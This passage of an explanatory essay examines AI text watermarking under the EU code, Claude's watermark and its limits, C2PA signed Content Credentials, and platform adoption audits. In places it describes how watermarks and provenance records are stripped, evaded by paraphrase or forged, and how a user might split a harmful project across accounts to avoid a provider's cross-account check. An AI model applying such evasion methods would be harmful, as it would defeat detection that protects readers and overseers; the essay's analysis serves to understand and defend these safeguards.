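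Even a perfect statistical test can lead to a false accusation, because a watermark shows only that Claude probably processed the words. Anthropic says the detector cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". If Claude corrects only the grammar, it chooses few words, and the signal may be too faint to detect. If it translates an essay that a student wrote in another language, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark, just as an essay invented by Claude would. Mowshowitz accepts that there will be some unfortunate cases and expects people to adapt quickly, which seems optimistic for schools with zero-tolerance rules. A sensible school would treat a flag as a reason to ask how the student used Claude.

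A missing watermark is even weaker evidence, because AI text may never have had one, may have lost it, or may be too short to carry a reliable signal. Anthropic warns of these possibilities, but readers may still take a negative result as proof that a human wrote the text. That mistake becomes more tempting as watermarks become common, and it helps the people who removed theirs. The Code requires detection results to be easy to understand, but its measure on presenting them doesn't explicitly state that a negative result is inconclusive.

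### Open-weight models and restricted detectors

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it with or without a watermark. The Code encourages developers to build watermarks into the models they supply to others, but no European regulator can practically supervise every copy on a private computer. Selby adds that such a model only has to be good enough to reword Claude's output, not to rival Claude, and that there will be too many models of that kind to control.

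Defenders can reply only that this route takes more effort than using a hosted chatbot, so a mandate still covers the people who accept the default. That reply is fair for casual users, but it also means the rule does least about the people with the strongest reason to deceive. Mowshowitz notes that the requirement has no minimum model size, so the EU could in theory pursue even tiny open models. He thinks a serious attempt would be bad, and doesn't expect one.

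Restricting access to detectors involves a similar trade-off. A public detector would let honest writers check their own work, but people removing watermarks could also use it to check whether they had succeeded. The procedure in the 2023 proof works without a public detector, so secrecy mainly hinders less sophisticated removers. *Watermarking considered overrated?* argues that protecting a watermark may also require withholding information about a model from outside researchers, including some whose work would make AI safer.

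### What a weak watermark is good for

Zhang, Barak and their co-authors allow three practical uses for weak watermarks, and the European system serves them unequally.

Watermarks are best suited to keeping AI text out of training data, because nobody is trying to hide the text's origin and mistakes do little harm. A 5 percent false positive rate would be disastrous for a school, but a developer would lose only a twentieth of its human-written text. However, Anthropic's key detects only Claude's output. To filter out other companies' output too, a developer needs bulk access to their detectors, and AI developers are not on the Code's list of experts with a right to the text detectors. Until companies agree to share, each can mostly filter out only its own text.

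Aaronson and Mowshowitz care most about using watermarks to make casual misuse harder. This depends less on the strength of the watermark than on whether anyone checks for it. A student who knows that the university has no access to a detector has little reason to worry, and in December 2026 access was only beginning. Easy paraphrasing also limits the effect, so it should be greatest among people who cheat on impulse.

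Tracing exact copies works technically, but Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, the organization or the conversation. An investigator who finds it in a batch of fake reviews learns that Claude probably helped write them, but would need other records to find out who asked. Aaronson says that a watermark could also carry the model version and perhaps a timestamp. One of his commenters predicts that companies will eventually add user IDs, regardless of what they promise now. That would make tracing much more useful to investigators, but it would take away the anonymity that Anthropic currently promises its users.

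## The case for signing content at its source

Zhang and colleagues think that in many cases of disinformation, verifying where content came from is more important than detecting AI, and they point to cryptography as a way to verify it. In their survey of earlier work, they mention a scheme that hides a publicly checkable signature in a model's text, but this is still a watermark, and the theorem covers it.

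Zhang and Barak's remark fits the open standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies formed in 2021. But they don't mention C2PA there or in their blog post, so its supporters can't claim that the two endorse it.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a certain key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. The signer's software creates two linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to publish.

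To sign a photograph, the software computes its hash, a short string that depends on every bit of the file. C2PA uses SHA-256, which produces 256 bits whatever the size of the file. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The software then computes the signature from the hash and the private key. A reader's software hashes the photograph again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches the new hash.

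The reader also has to know whose key it is, since anyone can create a pair of keys and claim to be the BBC. A certificate authority checks applicants and signs a certificate that ties each key to its holder. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts, reports that an early version of C2PA's standard treated media as trusted even when people had signed it with certificates they issued to themselves. C2PA now keeps a list of approved authorities.

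### A news photograph, from camera to reader

A Content Credential is a signed provenance record made under this standard. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses a photograph as its main example. Suppose a photographer covers a flood with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes statements that include details about itself, a thumbnail and hashes that tie the record to the photograph. It signs a list of these statements and embeds the whole record in the image file. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the camera can do this offline with a key stored inside it.

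A picture editor at the newspaper crops the photograph. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard adds a second record, signed with the program's own key, that describes the crop, refers to the original photograph and contains a new hash. A reader's software can check the new hash directly, but it can fully verify the camera's record only if it has the original photograph. Otherwise it has to rely on the editing program having checked that record at the time of the crop.

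The newspaper publishes the picture with a small "Cr" icon. When a reader clicks the icon, the software checks the signature, the certificate and the hashes, then shows the picture's history. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a record "valid" if it is intact, even if the signer is unknown, and "trusted" if the signer is on the C2PA list.

Someone could also raise the water level using a program that ignores the standard. If the program leaves the old record in place, the hash no longer matches and the reader gets a warning, but if it removes the record, the reader finds none.

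Even the intact record may not name the photographer or the newspaper. C2PA left attribution to people and organizations out of the core standard to protect privacy, and its approved authorities issue certificates to products such as cameras and editing programs. Some groups are developing extensions that add names. Without such an extension, the reader learns which products handled the picture but has to rely on the newspaper's website to know that it published the picture.

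### Why the theorem does not reach signatures

Someone removing a watermark only needs an output the detector doesn't flag, and almost any good essay qualifies. Forging a signature is harder because almost no possible file has a signature that the reader's software would accept as valid. The random walk in the 2023 proof would practically never reach such a file, and the quality oracle wouldn't help, because a picture's appearance gives no clue to the signature it would need.

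A signature is easier to remove than a watermark because it is stored alongside the content, so deleting it leaves the picture unchanged. But removing a signature doesn't help someone pass off a fake as a newspaper's photograph. The digital rights group EFF considers signing camera images more workable than watermarking AI images, because publishers want to keep the signature.

That argument doesn't extend to a Content Credential that identifies a video as AI-generated. Someone who wants to pass the video off as real has a reason to discard the credential, which is easier to remove than a good watermark.

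Another advantage of signatures is that being able to check one doesn't enable anyone to make one. Anthropic offers a free public checker for the Content Credentials that Claude attaches to files. Unlike a public watermark detector, this checker doesn't help attackers.

C2PA goes too far when it writes that faking a Content Credential would require breaking current cryptographic standards. Exploiting the flaw with self-issued certificates did not require that, and neither would stealing a key. A forger might also photograph a high-quality print of a fake. Unless the camera could detect the print, it would correctly record that it had taken the picture.

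### Truth, missing records and text

The NSA and its partners state that the record alone isn't enough to determine whether content is "true". A newspaper can sign a staged photograph, and a government can sign a false statement. The agencies add that Content Credentials can help establish who made something and when, where and how, but not why.

Official advice conflicts on how to treat media with a missing provenance record. The NSA and its partners write that a missing record should not automatically make media less trustworthy, because people may withhold information for privacy or lack the technology. C2PA advises readers to treat content with missing or invalid records "cautiously". The World Privacy Forum observes that C2PA does not aim to judge whether content is trustworthy, but that missing C2PA metadata can still count against an item.

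The NSA's position seems right for most pictures, since most genuine ones still have no record. C2PA's advice makes more sense for a source known to sign everything. If a ministry has signed all its videos for years, an unsigned video of the minister deserves suspicion. It would be wrong to treat a bystander's unsigned video of a flood the same way, and a rule that did so would mostly hurt people who use older phones or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

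Text is the hardest case for signing at the source. C2PA (2026) extended the standard to plain text documents in version 2.3, which helps when someone passes on the whole document. But when someone pastes a paragraph into an email, the record normally isn't copied with it. Even if it were, its hash would match the full document, not the paragraph. An author can publish a separate signature for a text, but an ordinary signature check fails if a single comma changes.

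### Who stands behind a text?

*Watermarking considered overrated?*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that readers mostly want to know whether the purported author endorses a text, and that a signature can show this whatever tools the author used. If a minister signs a speech that a chatbot drafted, the minister is responsible for it. A watermark would show that a chatbot drafted the speech, but not whether the minister had ever seen it.

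The case for signing content at its source is persuasive for official statements and journalism. Signing doesn't help a professor who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay, because a student who cheats will also sign the chatbot's work as their own. The post concedes that cheating is a real loss, but considers it worth accepting if watermarks would restrict safety research.

Three of the four replies describe other tasks that signatures can't do. One commenter wants watermarks so that developers can filter AI text out of training data, arguing that a model trained to predict text might become dangerous if it began predicting what a deceptive superintelligence would write. Another suggests that an AI provider could use watermarks to detect when one account's output becomes another account's input. This might expose someone who splits a harmful project between accounts so that no single one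 looks suspicious, though the commenter admits that a summary by a weaker model could defeat the check. A third expects many spammers to be too unsophisticated to remove a watermark, even if spam filters looked for it.

The fourth commenter calls watermarking a lost cause and proposes a global database of signed content, in which readers decide which origins to trust. The commenter accepts that this would not reveal which tools an author used, but considers it the best available option. Together, the replies suggest that the post is right about what readers usually need but underrates what AI companies could do with watermarks internally.

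### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Membership figures overstate adoption. In January 2025, the NSA reported that C2PA had over 200 members and that the closely affiliated Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe leads, had over 4,000. In February 2026, C2PA reported that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" had live applications of Content Credentials. This larger total presumably includes the initiative's members, so it doesn't mean that C2PA grew thirtyfold.

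C2PA's conformance program, which began in June 2025, is a stricter measure. By May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and over 120 other companies had expressed interest. Products outside the program may also follow the standard, but other software may not recognize their records.

Sony and Nikon belong to C2PA, but the NSA and its partners warned that some organizations would not be able to buy cameras that sign their pictures. The provenance record also has to stay intact through every step after the picture is taken. When YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" label in October 2024, the first video to carry it came from Truepic, an authentication company. According to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024), getting the label took a careful workflow.

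AI companies have moved faster. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images in 2024 and announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it had passed the conformance program. By August 2026, 82 organizations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the part of the EU Code that covers marking by AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

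Social media platforms are the weak point. In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential and posted it on eight platforms with default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

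The same month, the news outlet Indicator published an audit of 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, acknowledged that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a second audit with more than 200 items, found somewhat better results. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14 percent. Some failures began before the upload. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from its own meta.ai, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. TikTok joined that committee in July 2026.

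These audits measured whether platforms labeled AI content. Platforms can do that without Content Credentials, so the audits don't show how often a signed news photograph keeps its record. But the audits tested a fairly easy case, since the content came from major companies' tools and the platforms had promised to label it. In a separate test, Indicator found that just saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it removed the metadata that many platforms rely on.

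### Watermarks that lead back to a lost record

C2PA addresses lost records with the "Durable Content Credential", which adds a watermark, a fingerprint or both. The publisher stores a copy of the record in a searchable database, and the watermark contains a reference to that copy. A fingerprint is a value that software calculates from the picture or sound. Unlike with a hash, small edits to the content change it only slightly, so software can match near-copies.

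In the flood example, suppose a reader sees a screenshot of the newspaper's photograph. The screenshot has lost the signed record, but the reader's software finds the watermark and uses its reference to retrieve the original's record. The signature on that record is still valid. However, the screenshot has different pixels, so its hash doesn't match, and the reader has to compare it with the original to check for alterations.

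This fixes the most common failure, accidental loss of the record, as long as the database stays available and someone checks it. The NSA and its partners cite experiments that recovered records even from printed copies. But platforms that ignore records today could also ignore watermarks.

The combination of watermark, signed record and fingerprint is less reliable against someone who wants to hide the origin. The theorem applies to the watermark, and the signed record is easy to discard. A fingerprint may do better if the remover makes only small changes. The tracing test by Harel-Canada and colleagues gives some support for this, but it involved only two possible origins, and searching a database of millions would produce many more false matches. A remover who accepts a quite different picture or essay can also escape the fingerprint.

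Combining the methods also creates a new risk. C2PA acknowledges that people can sometimes fake watermarks. If a forger copied the newspaper's watermark onto a doctored flood picture, the software would retrieve the genuine signed record of a different image. Software should therefore present a recovered record as a possible match and show the original image beside it. If it displayed the same badge as for an intact signature, a forger could get that badge without forging a signature.

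None of this helps with content that never had a record, or with content that is signed but false. OpenAI's system is simpler and has the same gap. It adds Google's SynthID watermark to images alongside the signed record, so the watermark can still show that OpenAI's tools made an image if the record is lost. If its public checker finds neither, OpenAI draws no conclusion. The company extended its provenance work to audio in July 2026 and to text in the EU that October.

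For text, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models* (2026) combines the two ideas more closely. Its watermark uses a new kind of signature that still verifies after a limited number of substitutions, but that nobody can forge for a text that differs greatly from every signed text. When the detector finds the watermark, it also identifies the original text. This would address both the problem of a changed comma invalidating a signature and the problem of a watermark being copied onto other text. It is still a weak watermark, because a rewrite that goes beyond the permitted substitutions can remove it.
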